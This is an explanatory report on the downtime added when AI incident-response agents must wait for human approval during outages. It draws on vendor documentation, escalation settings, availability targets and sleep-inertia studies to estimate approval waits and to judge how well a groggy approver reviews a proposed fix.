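# Waiting for human approval during outages: added downtime, hurried review, and when an AI agent may act first

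## How an AI agent's fix comes to wait for a person

An AI operations agent investigates outages in running software and proposes or carries out fixes. It is typically a large language model connected to a company's monitoring data, records of past incidents and server controls. Engineers used to do most of this work, taking turns on call day and night. An agent can now diagnose a problem and propose a specific fix, such as restarting a service or undoing a release, within minutes of the first alert. In many companies, it must wait for a person to approve the fix before carrying it out. The outage continues while that person wakes up, finds a laptop and reads the proposal.

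### One fault, from alert to recovery

Microsoft sells an agent of this kind called Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running. Microsoft describes a fault at 3:47 in the morning to show how the agent works.

The alert, "High memory on prod-api", comes through PagerDuty, a commercial service that takes alarms from monitoring software and contacts the engineer on duty. The "prod" marks a program that serves live customers. The agent acknowledges the incident and finds that memory use is at 94% and has been rising for two hours. The deployment history shows no recent release, and the agent's record of earlier incidents includes a similar fault on 15 January 2026 that a restart fixed. The agent posts a proposal to the incident thread to restart the service, with these findings as evidence and two buttons, Approve and Deny. After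 someone presses Approve, the agent restarts the service, finds that memory use has fallen to 42% and closes the incident.

Microsoft doesn't say how long it takes for someone to press the button. Software handles the steps before and after, but the click depends on a person who, in Microsoft's account, is asleep when the alert fires. The approval wait runs from when the proposal is ready until a person approves or refuses it, including the time spent on review. At 94% memory use, the program is probably still answering requests, but if memory runs out during the wait, it will slow down or crash, causing an outage.

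Marketing for these products tends to blur this point. In *Automate Incident Response*, Microsoft promises that by the time the engineer wakes, the incident is either resolved or has a recommendation ready for approval. A comparison on the same page lists the engineer's sleep as interrupted without the agent and uninterrupted with it. If a fix needs approval at 3:47 a.m. and the engineer sleeps through the night, the fix waits until morning.

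*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar real case at Amazon, on the team that runs the AI coding assistant Kiro. At 2:33 AM on a Sunday night, an alarm fired because responses from one model were stalling midway. The team's AI agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, ruling out competing explanations and recommending a next step. The on-call engineer read it and typed one sentence, choosing between escalating the problem and fixing a bug. The agent has only read access to the company's cloud accounts, so people decide what to do and make the repair themselves.

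### Who has to wake up

An on-call engineer must be available, even outside working hours, to deal with urgent faults within an agreed time. Google's *Being On-Call* describes teams with a primary and a secondary engineer on duty. In some teams, the secondary takes pages (urgent phone alerts) that the primary misses. Google recommends at least eight engineers for a team at a single site, so that with week-long shifts nobody is on call more than one week in four. It also favours splitting a team between distant time zones where possible, because night shifts damage people's health. A company with such a split has a much smaller approval problem than one whose only approver is asleep.

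Escalation means passing a page to the next person when the first does not answer. According to PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics*, the service notifies the first person immediately, then waits a set time for a response before notifying the next. The default wait is 30 minutes, though a team can cut it to one minute. With the default, if the primary engineer sleeps through a page at 3:47, the secondary engineer gets it at 4:17.

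An agent can interrupt this chain without anyone intending it. PagerDuty treats an acknowledgement as a sign that someone is working on the incident, so it stops escalating and sending notifications. Microsoft's agent acknowledges incidents within seconds. Microsoft has customers connect it with an individual PagerDuty user's key, because the agent can't acknowledge incidents properly with a general key. The engineer's phone may therefore sound once and then go quiet, with a proposal ready and nobody awake to read it. The agent can also post to a chat channel or send an email, but neither is likely to wake anyone. A team that wants approval at night needs a separate page to the approver that keeps escalating until a person answers.

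The delay also depends on when that page goes out. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, describes an arrangement in which the phone stays silent until the agent has investigated and written a fix. The engineer gets more sleep and wakes to a specific proposal, but waking up now happens after the investigation instead of during it. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes and the engineer needs five to reach a keyboard. If the page goes out at the first alert, the engineer is ready before the fix is, and approval adds only the time it takes to review. Holding the page until the fix is ready adds the five minutes as well.

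Large outages bring in more people, and someone has to direct them. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, describes Google's system, which follows a US standard for emergencies such as wildfires. An incident commander coordinates the response, an operations lead works on the fault and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Google's *Managing Incidents* uses an invented outage to show why these roles are strict. Mary, the on-call engineer, phones a colleague, who calls Malcolm. Malcolm deploys a change without telling Mary, and the servers restart with it and crash. Google's rule is that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. An agent acting alone during a large outage could do what Malcolm did, which is a reason to have the commander decide on its proposals. Some vendors are instead giving the agent the commander's role. *AI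 agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on one such product, from NeuBird AI, in which the agent calls on people when a decision needs human judgement.

### Where approval passes to the machine

Microsoft's example runs in Review mode, an approve-first arrangement in which the agent does nothing to the infrastructure until a person consents. In Autonomous mode, which is act-first, the agent would have restarted the program as soon as it chose the fix and reported afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments and routine checks. It suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of incident in which people consistently approve them. This advice depends on how carefully people review the recommendations, since consistent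 approval could mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody was checking.

In Review mode, only users with the administrator role for the agent can approve a proposal, so an on-call engineer without that role can read it but can't act on it. The approval buttons appear only for operations on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, and the agent sends emails and posts messages without asking for approval.

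The default settings do not match the advice. A new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, the set of rules for handling a given type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode and takes precedence. When a customer connects PagerDuty, Microsoft also offers a ready-made plan that handles the highest-priority incidents fully autonomously. The agent cannot change anything until the customer grants it permission, and it never runs delete commands. Still, a company could believe that a person approves every fix in production when its settings don't require it, so it should check them before debating whether to keep approval.

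Google uses a finer scale. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, define five levels of autonomy by which tasks remain with people.

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Machine | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Machine | Person | Machine |
| L3, high autonomy | Machine | Machine, for well-defined cases | Machine |
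| L4, full autonomy | Machine | Machine | Machine, including novel faults that take several steps |

Approval moves from a person to the machine at L3. Kiro's agent sits at about L1 and Microsoft's Review mode at L2. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move to L3 a critical step and require an agent to show high precision on well-defined scenarios first. Google's own agent, AI Operator, works at both L2 and L3. It needs a person to accept its proposals for critical operations, but it handles minor incidents alone unless a safety check sends an action back for approval.

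### Why a few minutes matter

Companies usually set a target for availability, the share of time in which a service works. Small differences between targets make a large difference to the downtime allowed. Google's *Availability Table* shows that a target of 99.9% allows 2.16 hours of downtime in a quarter, 99.99% allows 12.96 minutes, and 99.999% allows 1.30 minutes.

Google's typical paging response times are 5 minutes for user-facing or otherwise urgent services and 30 minutes for less sensitive systems. With a 99.99% availability target, a five-minute response uses up nearly two fifths of the quarter's allowed downtime before anyone has looked at the fault. At 99.9%, a 30-minute response uses less than a quarter of it. At 99.999%, no paged engineer could respond in time, so a fix that waits for one misses the target. These figures assume a complete outage. Where only some requests fail,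 Google recommends counting the share of failed operations instead, so a minute of waiting uses up proportionately less of the allowance.

*The Calculus of Service Availability*, by Google engineers, gives an example of a service with a 99.99% target, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. The other systems it depends on account for 26 of them, leaving 27. The team expects one complete outage a year and three smaller ones that each affect a fifth of the service, for a total equivalent to 1.6 complete outages. Dividing 27 by 1.6 gives a permitted recovery time of about 17 minutes per outage, measured from when users first feel the malfunction until normal service returns. The team allots two minutes to detecting the fault, five to getting an engineer started and ten to the fix.

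Within those 17 minutes, an agent can investigate during the five that the engineer needs to get started. A quick diagnosis then leaves most of the remaining ten for the engineer to read the proposal and act on it. An approval step can therefore fit if the first engineer answers the page. One missed page on PagerDuty's default setting adds a 30-minute delay, nearly twice the whole allowance. Both the time approvers take in practice and the recovery time that vendors say their agents save need to be measured. Companies usually report recovery time as an average, either MTTR or mean time to mitigation, but Davidovič argues in *Incident Metrics in SRE* that both averages are poor guides to decisions.

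*The Calculus of Service Availability* argues that by the time a person is online to switch traffic to a backup, the service has probably exceeded its allowed downtime. It recommends automatic rollbacks once a team trusts its monitoring. This argument for automation only partly applies to AI agents. A scripted rollback does the same thing every time, so engineers can test it in advance. Microsoft, by contrast, advertises that its agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another. This flexibility lets the agent deal with faults for which nobody wrote a script, but it also makes the agent's next action harder to vouch for in advance.

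### What the approver is there to catch

Agents do propose wrong fixes, which fail to help or make the outage worse. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but finds that they still struggle to tell causes from correlations. The 3:47 proposal shows how such a mistake could look convincing, since its main support is that a restart worked last time. A restart empties a program's memory whatever filled it, so the earlier success is weak evidence of the cause, and memory that has climbed twice may well climb again. Google warns its human engineers against the same mistake of assuming that an alert they are seeing for the fourth time has the same cause as before.

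How much such an error matters depends on the action. In another of Microsoft's sample proposals, the agent warns that a restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. If the diagnosis is wrong, the company loses about a minute and still has its original fault. It would usually lose more time by waking someone to ask. Other actions can do far more damage, and the risk also depends on timing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that diverting traffic away from one group of servers is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk when the region is at its busiest. They add that an agent's mistake can spread further and faster than a human operator's.

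Approval can stop a wrong fix of that sort only if the approver examines it, and the pressure to end the wait makes careful examination harder. Each minute spent on the evidence prolongs the outage, while customers are affected and managers may be asking when it will end. Google's account of on-call work describes how people under such stress act immediately and without reflection instead of reasoning deliberately. An approver who presses the button on sight delays the fix without checking it. Whoever decides whether to keep the approval therefore has to weigh the harm from the wrong fixes a tired person would actually stop against the minutes every right fix spends waiting.

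## Measuring the downtime that approval adds

An approval step prolongs an outage only while a fix is ready to run and waiting for approval. Before that, the agent is still investigating, which would take just as long if it could act without approval. Approval time therefore starts when the proposal is ready, not when the alert fires.

### What to record

Two timestamps give the total approval wait: when the proposal was ready and when the approver decided. Adding the approver's arrival splits that total into absence and review:

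approval wait = max(0, approver's arrival − proposal ready) + review time

The expression max(0, …) means the larger of zero and the difference. Review starts once the approver and the proposal are both there. If an engineer reaches the keyboard two minutes before the proposal appears, the first term is zero and approval adds only the review time. If the engineer arrives three minutes after the proposal, approval adds those three minutes as well.

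Measuring the approver's absence separately from the review is useful because the two delays have different remedies. Paging the approver earlier or escalating sooner shortens the absence, and clearer evidence shortens the review. A team that sees only the total may press approvers to read faster when the main problem is that they were paged too late.

| Moment | What marks it | What people mistake for it |
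|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring software raises the alarm | A person declaring an incident later |
| Page | The paging service phones someone who may approve | A chat post or email from the agent |
| Proposal ready | The agent posts a specific action for approval | An early theory about the cause |
| Arrival | The approver opens the proposal or writes in the incident channel | An acknowledgement |
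| Decision | The approver presses Approve or Deny | The action finishing |
| Recovery | Users' requests succeed again | Someone closing the ticket |

These times are recorded in different systems. PagerDuty's *Incidents* describes a timeline for each incident that timestamps every status change, action and notification, including the page. Microsoft keeps an audit trail of what its agent did, when the operation ran and whether it worked. The fields it lists do not include the time of the proposal, so a team has to take that from the incident thread. Microsoft also shows how many incidents are "pending user action", but this count does not measure how long they have been waiting.

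Waiting time should be recorded separately for approved and refused proposals. Every minute of waiting prolongs the outage when the proposed fix is right, but when the approver refuses a wrong fix, the wait has kept that fix from being applied.

Each proposal also needs its own row. If an agent posts four proposals at once, the last one waits while the engineer reviews the other three, and a single figure for the whole incident would hide that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a related measure for AI developers: how long their staff take to review a problem and bring it under control once AI monitors have correctly flagged it. That time includes the repair, but it starts at much the same point as the approval wait. The paper warns that review teams are small and that a surge of flags could overwhelm them. A large outage could do the same to an on-call engineer.

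### How quickly people arrive

The best public figures on how long responders take to arrive come from incident.io, which sells incident-management software. Its *Metrics beyond MTTx* analysed more than 100,000 incidents at organisations ranging from ten-person startups to Fortune 500 companies. It measured time to mobilise, from the alert to the first message a person writes in the incident's Slack or Teams channel. The median was 4.1 minutes at companies with fewer than 250 employees, 4.4 minutes at those with 250 to 999, and 4.7 minutes at larger ones. Each figure is the median of the customers' own medians, so a company with thousands of incidents counts no more than one with a few dozen.

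Responses to overnight incidents take nearly twice as long to start. A night-time median of just under seven minutes and a daytime median of around three and a half would fit incident.io's hourly chart, whose axis stops at 400 seconds (6 minutes 40 seconds). Doubling the all-hours medians would give a night-time figure of eight or nine minutes, which is beyond the chart's range. Those medians already include the night, whereas "twice as long" compares night with day.

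At the median company, 16 to 17% of escalations move up a level because the first person does not respond, and 23.2% of pages arrive during sleeping hours. The overnight share depends heavily on where a company's engineers and users are. incident.io gets about 36% of its pages overnight because its engineers are in London and most of its users are in the United States. incident.io doesn't break down missed pages by hour, but people presumably miss more of them when asleep, so the escalation rate may be higher at night.

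This data comes from a vendor's own customers, who have all bought a tool for organising incidents and may respond faster than other companies. The measure can also record engineers as late if they start debugging without writing anything, which incident.io acknowledges, or as early if they type "looking" before getting out of bed. Still, the figures come from timestamps rather than a survey, and they are good enough for a first estimate until a team has its own. Response times also vary a good deal with practice. Responders at incident.io itself mobilise in about a minute and a half, so they would be at the keyboard before most agents had finished investigating.

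### A night-time outage in numbers

Suppose an alert fires at night and the paging service phones the on-call engineer at once. The example needs four assumptions:

- The engineer starts work seven minutes after the page, which rounds up the top of incident.io's chart.
- The first engineer answers 84% of the time. In the other 16%, the service waits ten minutes before paging a second engineer, who also takes seven, so the approver arrives at 17 minutes.
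- The agent has a proposal ready four minutes after the alert. Microsoft advertises that its agent picks up PagerDuty incidents within one to two minutes and finds the cause in two to five, which makes three to seven in all. Four is towards the quick end of a vendor's claim.
- The review takes three minutes. No source supports this figure, and a team should replace it first.

If the first engineer answers, the approval wait is 7 − 4 + 3 = 6 minutes. If the page goes to the second engineer, the wait is 17 − 4 + 3 = 16 minutes. The mean wait is 0.84 × 6 + 0.16 × 16 = 7.6 minutes, nearly half of the 17 minutes allowed for recovery in the Google engineers' example of a 99.99% service.

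If the phone doesn't ring until the proposal is ready, as in the arrangement Dhandala describes, the waits become 10 and 20 minutes. The mean rises to 11.6 minutes, an increase equal to the four minutes the investigation takes. A team might accept the extra delay if the agent resolves many alerts without human help.

| Arrangement | First engineer answers (84%) | First engineer misses the page (16%) | Mean wait |
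|---|---|---|---|
| Page goes out with the alert | 6 min | 16 min | 7.6 min |
| Page goes out with the proposal | 10 min | 20 min | 11.6 min |
| Page with the alert, 30 minutes before escalation | 6 min | 36 min | 10.8 min |
| Page with the alert, daytime arrival in 3.5 minutes | 3 min | 12.5 min | 4.5 min |
| Page with the alert, proposal ready only after 13.6 minutes | 3 min | 6.4 min | 3.5 min |

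PagerDuty's default escalation delay of 30 minutes adds 3.2 minutes to mean downtime compared with a ten-minute delay, all of it from the one outage in six in which the first engineer sleeps through the page. Teams can shorten the delay by changing a setting, without giving up any checking. The table assumes that the second engineer always answers, so missed pages actually add somewhat more downtime than it shows.

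The last row uses the 13 minutes 35 seconds that the Kiro team's agent took to reach a diagnosis. When the agent is this slow, the engineer is usually ready before it finishes, so approval adds little more than the time needed for review. The outage still lasts longer, because the decision comes about 17 minutes after the alert instead of 10. A shorter approval wait can therefore result from a slower agent. Approval also adds more downtime as agents get faster. Once the agent finishes investigating before the engineer is ready to review, making it faster only lengthens the wait for approval and doesn't shorten the outage.

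The three-minute figure for review may be too low. In *Metrics beyond MTTx*, the median time from an alert to confirming that the incident is real ranges from 13.0 minutes at small companies to 19.9 at the largest. People need four or five minutes to start work, so engineers who investigate for themselves apparently spend about ten minutes or more deciding whether anything is wrong. An approver who finishes in three is relying on the agent's account of the evidence. If a team wants approvers to check the logs themselves and that takes ten minutes, the 7.6-minute mean rises to 14.6.

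A team with real data should apply the formula to each outage and then average the results. Applying it to average arrival times underestimates the wait whenever some approvers arrive before the proposal, because the minutes they wait for the agent cancel out minutes that other proposals wait for an approver. In the daytime row, the average arrival time is 5.1 minutes, which would give a wait of 4.1 minutes instead of the correct 4.5.

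### Records that make the wait look shorter

Many companies already track the time to acknowledge a page, but an engineer can acknowledge one on a phone without getting up, so that time doesn't show when the approver arrived. *New ways to track MTTA* (2026) explains that incident.io now records the mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) automatically. Chris Evans, a co-founder of incident.io, writes in *Going beyond MTTx and measuring “good” incident management* (2025) that acknowledgement "usually means someone half-asleep swiped a notification". If an engineer acknowledges the page after one minute, the proposal is ready after four, and the engineer reaches the laptop after seven, the true wait is three minutes, but the formula gives zero if the team uses the acknowledgement as the arrival time. If the team then calculates review time by subtraction, it counts those three minutes as review, although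 the engineer hadn't yet reached the laptop.

Acknowledgement-time statistics can omit missed pages. Metabase, a maker of data-analysis software, publishes database queries for calculating these times. It sensibly advises separating office hours from nights, reporting the median and the 90th percentile, and leaving out acknowledgements by bots. However, its queries also leave out every incident that nobody acknowledged. If engineers answer eight of ten night-time pages after five minutes each and never answer the other two, the median and the 90th percentile are both five minutes, even though a fifth of the pages went unanswered.

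Researchers who test AI agents face the same problem with runs that never finish. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running systems, stops each attempt after 1,800 seconds and counts unfinished attempts as 1,800 seconds in the average. A team can treat unanswered pages the same way. With a 30-minute cap on the two missed pages, the median in the example stays at five minutes but the 90th percentile rises to 30. The cap understates the real delay, which might have lasted until morning, so the team should also report the number of unanswered pages.

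When an agent acknowledges an incident, it stops PagerDuty's escalation and can also distort the measured acknowledgement time. Microsoft's agent uses an individual's key, so the records may attribute its acknowledgement to that person, and following Metabase's advice to exclude bots would then not remove it. A company's recorded acknowledgement time would fall to seconds in the month it installed the agent, even if the approver was still asleep.

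PagerDuty partly guards against the halted escalation with an optional acknowledgement timeout, after which an unresolved incident returns to its triggered state and escalation resumes. incident.io's *Repeating acknowledged escalations* describes a similar setting that restarts escalation if the alert is still firing. Either setting would eventually wake somebody, but the approval wait would then include the whole timeout. A better arrangement, which matches the 7.6-minute case, keeps the agent out of the chain of people. PagerDuty does this with its own agent, Paige, in a feature still in early access. According to PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, the agent starts investigating when the incident begins, alongside the people on call, and does not replace or delay a page.

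Product documentation describes how a team's combination of tools should behave, but a test is more reliable. The team can fire a harmless alert with the agent in approve-first mode, tell the first engineer not to respond, and see whether the second engineer's phone rings. If it doesn't, the 16-minute wait in the example has no upper limit.

### Waiting for access

Approval is of no use if the person who gives it can't reach the controls, or if nobody present has permission to use them. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has published unusually frank accounts of such delays. In the clearest case, on 6 February 2025, an employee handling a complaint about a phishing site accidentally switched off the company's R2 storage service, and every R2 request failed for 59 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the incident.

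The team identified the cause at 08:42. At 08:46 the on-call engineer tried to switch the service back on, but the internal tool for doing so itself depended on R2. At 08:49 the engineer called an operations team with deeper access to the systems, and that team began the repair at 08:57. Fifteen of the 59 minutes passed between identifying the cause and beginning the repair, including eight spent waiting for the operations team after the call. An AI agent with a correct diagnosis and instant approval would have lost the same time if it had relied on the same tool.

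Cloudflare responded partly by requiring investigators to get consent from a manager or another authorised person before disabling a product outside the recommended remedies. The approval applies to the action that caused the outage, not to the repair. An abuse complaint can usually wait a few minutes for a second opinion without adding downtime, whereas waiting for approval during an outage can prolong it.

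Access controls hindered repairs again later that year. Cloudflare's network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and on 5 December it failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications behind it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both cases security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the fix, and that some internal systems had gone down too. Cloudflare does not say how many minutes this added to either outage. The November failure also took down Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, which the login to its customer dashboard relies on. Customers who were not already logged in and had no access token could not change their own settings.

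An outage can also make an Approve button unusable, because the button usually sits in a chat channel or web portal behind a company login, and any of these can fail. The approver may also lack the administrator role that Microsoft requires. In the formula, an approver has arrived only when someone with the necessary permission has the proposal open and a working button to approve it.

Some delays in reaching a system are not approval waits. On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut itself down, disrupting the journeys of more than 700,000 people. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the on-call engineer ran out of remote options and then took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. The system also could not readily verify the engineer's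 login details. The restart did not solve the problem because the flight plan that had caused the failure was still at the front of a queue, and it shut the system down again each time the connection returned. The engineers asked the manufacturer for help more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

It would be wrong to count that hour and a half as a delay in applying the right fix, because no right fix existed yet. The journey still delayed the engineers, who could not rule out a restart until someone had performed one. Similarly, if an agent waits 16 minutes for permission to try a restart that turns out to be harmless but useless, it also starts looking for the real cause 16 minutes late. A team should note these cases separately, because the formula measures the wait correctly, but the team has to read through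 the incident to learn whether the wait lengthened the outage.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, with few tools. On 7 April, more than 200 staff practised using the new methods. Drills like this can also supply measurements, which most teams will be short of. At incident.io's rates, a company with 40 pages a quarter would get about nine during sleeping hours, and the first engineer would miss one or two of them. Nine pages are far too few to tell a missed-page rate of 10% from one of 30%.

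Measuring how long an approver takes to arrive doesn't require an agent. Several years of old pages will show how long engineers took to start work at night, provided that someone takes the start time from the first real message in the incident channel and not from the acknowledgement. The agent's proposal times can come from recent incidents at any hour, because they don't depend on the time of day. Putting both into the formula gives an estimate of the wait, even if no night-time approval has taken place yet. Review time is harder to measure. A drill in working hours can show whether the approval button works and how long a rested engineer spends on the evidence, but not what the same engineer would do with it seven minutes after waking.

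## Deciding just after being woken

An engineer who answers a page at 3:47 a.m. and reaches the keyboard seven minutes later still has sleep inertia, the temporary loss of alertness and mental performance after waking. If the first engineer misses the page, the second will be just as groggy. How much this matters depends on how long the impairment lasts and whether it makes engineers worse at noticing that a plausible diagnosis is wrong, the skill an approver most needs.

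### How quickly sleep inertia wears off

Recovery after waking is fast at first and then slow. *Sleep inertia* (Hilditch and McHill, 2019), a review of several decades of experiments, reports that people usually regain their pre-sleep performance within 30 minutes and sometimes within 15, but studies that test them for longer find small deficits for an hour or more. Blood flow in the brain stays below its pre-sleep level for up to half an hour, and the prefrontal regions, which handle planning and judgement, take longer than others to recover.

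Wertz and colleagues' 2006 study in the medical journal JAMA is one of the best-known measurements of mental performance just after waking. The University of Washington's *Sleep "Fog"* (2006) reports that nine people slept about eight hours a night at home for three weeks, then spent a week in a sleep laboratory. On the last day they added pairs of two-digit numbers 1, 21, 41 and 61 minutes after waking, and at intervals after that. One minute after waking, they scored 65% of their best result, which was worse than after 26 hours without sleep. The volunteers were healthy and rested and had practised the test hundreds of times, so an on-call engineer could well do worse.

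The University of Colorado Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation* reports that the most severe effects generally passed within ten minutes. The listed schedule has no test between the first and twenty-first minutes, so the ten-minute figure is less reliable than the 65%.

Jewett and colleagues (1999), in *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness*, followed people for four hours after a normal night's sleep and fitted a curve to their recovery:

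share of the initial impairment remaining = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since waking and τ is a constant that sets the speed of recovery. τ was 40 minutes for how alert people felt and 70 minutes for how well they performed. By this curve, 61% of the initial loss of alertness and 75% of the initial loss of performance remain twenty minutes after waking. These figures probably overstate how long sleep inertia lasts, because people become more alert during the morning anyway and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

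### Decisions in the first minutes

Adding numbers is very different from judging a proposed fix. Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck, psychologists at Victoria University in Melbourne, tested a closer task in *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997), published by the Fire Code Reform Centre. They used a fire alarm to wake 12 people aged 18 to 30 twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams. Each time, participants stayed in bed in dim light and played ten three-minute rounds of a firefighting simulation, sending a truck and a helicopter to fires that spread with the wind. Their score was the share of trees and houses they saved beyond what would have survived if they had done nothing.

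| Minutes after waking | Score after deep sleep, as a share of normal | Score after REM sleep, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | 104% |

In the worked example of a night-time outage, the engineer opens the proposal seven minutes after the page and decides at ten minutes. In the part of the table covering those minutes, people woken from deep sleep performed at about 70% of their normal level. Performance after REM sleep fell from 97% to 75%. This could be chance in such a small group, though Pisani and Bruck suggest that people can rouse themselves for a few minutes and then fade. Their 1999 journal article reports a slower recovery, with performance still down by as much as 20% after half an hour.

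A military exercise tested a task closer to reviewing evidence. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (Frech, Häusser and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a sign of how sudden waking affects tactical planning. The organisers woke ten junior reserve officers without warning at 3 a.m., after less than three hours' sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to plan a response to an enemy attack. The written briefing mixed relevant, irrelevant and misleading information, and an update halfway through forced a change of tactics. Ten other officers slept until 7:30 and did the same exercise an hour after waking. Eight of the officers woken at 3 a.m. failed, compared with three of the others.

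The woken officers did worse at separating relevant from irrelevant information, and at using cover and the forces available to them. Their logical and highly trained skills remained intact. An approver could similarly struggle if an agent's report lists ten true facts about a server and only two bear on the cause. The exercise combined short sleep, the low point of the body clock and sudden waking, so it can't show how much each contributed, but an on-call engineer at 3:47 a.m. may well have all three.

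### Whether sleepy people defer more

If sleep inertia makes people more suggestible, an approver who has just woken might accept whatever the agent proposes. Frech and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 104 students and staff at a German university. They phoned one group between 2:30 and 4:00 a.m. and the other between 2:30 and 4:00 p.m., then sent each person an online questionnaire to complete immediately. It measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. For example, people saw a figure before estimating the population of Rome, or a seller's asking price before making an offer on a house.

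The woken group rated its sleepiness at 5.25 out of 7, compared with 3.21 for the afternoon group, and reported putting in less effort. Yet the numbers influenced both groups about equally. The experiment had more than twice as many participants as the addition test, the firefighting simulation and the military exercise combined, and its statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect. This is good evidence against a large general rise in suggestibility after waking, though a small effect remains possible.

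This evidence is less reassuring about approval, because the tasks gave people little to check. An approver who makes less effort may never open the log that contradicts the agent, even if the agent's suggestion is no more persuasive than it would be during the day.

Two experiments on people who had stayed up all night, rather than just woken, point in opposite directions. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities, showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

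weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Students who had missed a night's sleep gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% for rested students. A weight of 50% means moving halfway towards the advice, such as changing a guess of 400 km to 450 km after hearing 500 km. Most of the increase went to the weaker adviser, whose estimates were off by 55% on average and who got a weight of 34% from the tired students and 22% from the rested ones. The better adviser got 53% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. An approver who gives bad advice more weight when tired is less likely to stop an unreliable agent's mistakes.

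In Berlin, 32 engineering students handled faults in a simulated life-support system using an automated aid, once by day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, they checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully and were less likely to accept a wrong one, but they fell behind on their secondary tasks. They had trained for hours, knew that the aid could be wrong and could inspect the relevant readings with a few clicks, whereas the students estimating distances had no way to check the advice. This difference may explain the conflicting results. If so, on-call engineers may benefit from the same training and from having the raw evidence one click from the approval button.

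None of these experiments tested whether an experienced engineer would catch a wrong software fix minutes after waking. Most participants were young, and few were doing their own job. Experience could protect an engineer's judgment, as training seems to have protected some of the officers' skills, or it could encourage a habit of approving familiar-looking proposals. The scores also don't convert into a catch rate, the share of wrong fixes that an approver stops. An engineer who scores 70% of normal in a firefighting simulation won't necessarily catch 70% as many wrong fixes as usual.

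### What makes it worse

The time of waking has a large effect on sleep inertia. In *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment*, Scheer and colleagues (2008) kept 12 adults on an artificial 28-hour day, so that they slept at different points in their body clock's cycle. The researchers woke them three times in each sleep period and measured how much their addition scores changed over the next 20 minutes. Sleep inertia was 3.6 times larger after waking between about 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. than after waking between 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. In *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023) write that the body clock's low point usually falls between 3 and 5 a.m. for people who normally sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

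Studies disagree on whether waking from deep sleep causes more sleep inertia. Many experiments find that it does, and Pisani and Bruck's scores point the same way, although the difference between their two kinds of waking wasn't statistically significant. Jewett and colleagues found no effect of sleep stage, but few of their participants woke from deep sleep. Hilditch and McHill find that the effect tends to appear in people who are already short of sleep and rarely in rested people. A company can't control which sleep stage a page interrupts, but it can do something about lost sleep.

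Hilditch and McHill describe an experiment in which people restricted to the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours performed 10% worse on waking than people allowed eight hours. On average, their performance hadn't returned to baseline 70 minutes later. An engineer near the end of a week of night pages may be in much the same state.

Someone who has just been woken can be stressed and still half asleep, so adrenaline may not make up for the grogginess, although firefighters have told researchers that they feel groggier when a call isn't urgent. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 24 participants who had slept only about four hours the night before. They napped in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, until an alarm gave them 30 seconds to take the wheel. People who woke from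 the deeper stages of sleep made more driving errors than people who were already awake. Their hearts beat faster, but their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, and those with faster heart rates tended to report more sleepiness. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to an automated system handing control to a sleeping person, although steering a car is very different from reading logs.

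Asking engineers whether they feel awake enough to decide is a weak safeguard. Pisani and Bruck found no significant correlation between how sleepy people felt and how well they performed. In another experiment that Hilditch and McHill review, people performed worse after a 30-minute nap at night than before it, but rated their performance as better.

### Waiting until the approver is awake

The usual advice is to wait after waking before making an important decision. Hilditch and Vincent (2023), in *Waking up to the call*, tell on-call workers to leave at least 20 minutes. During an outage, the service stays down while they wait.

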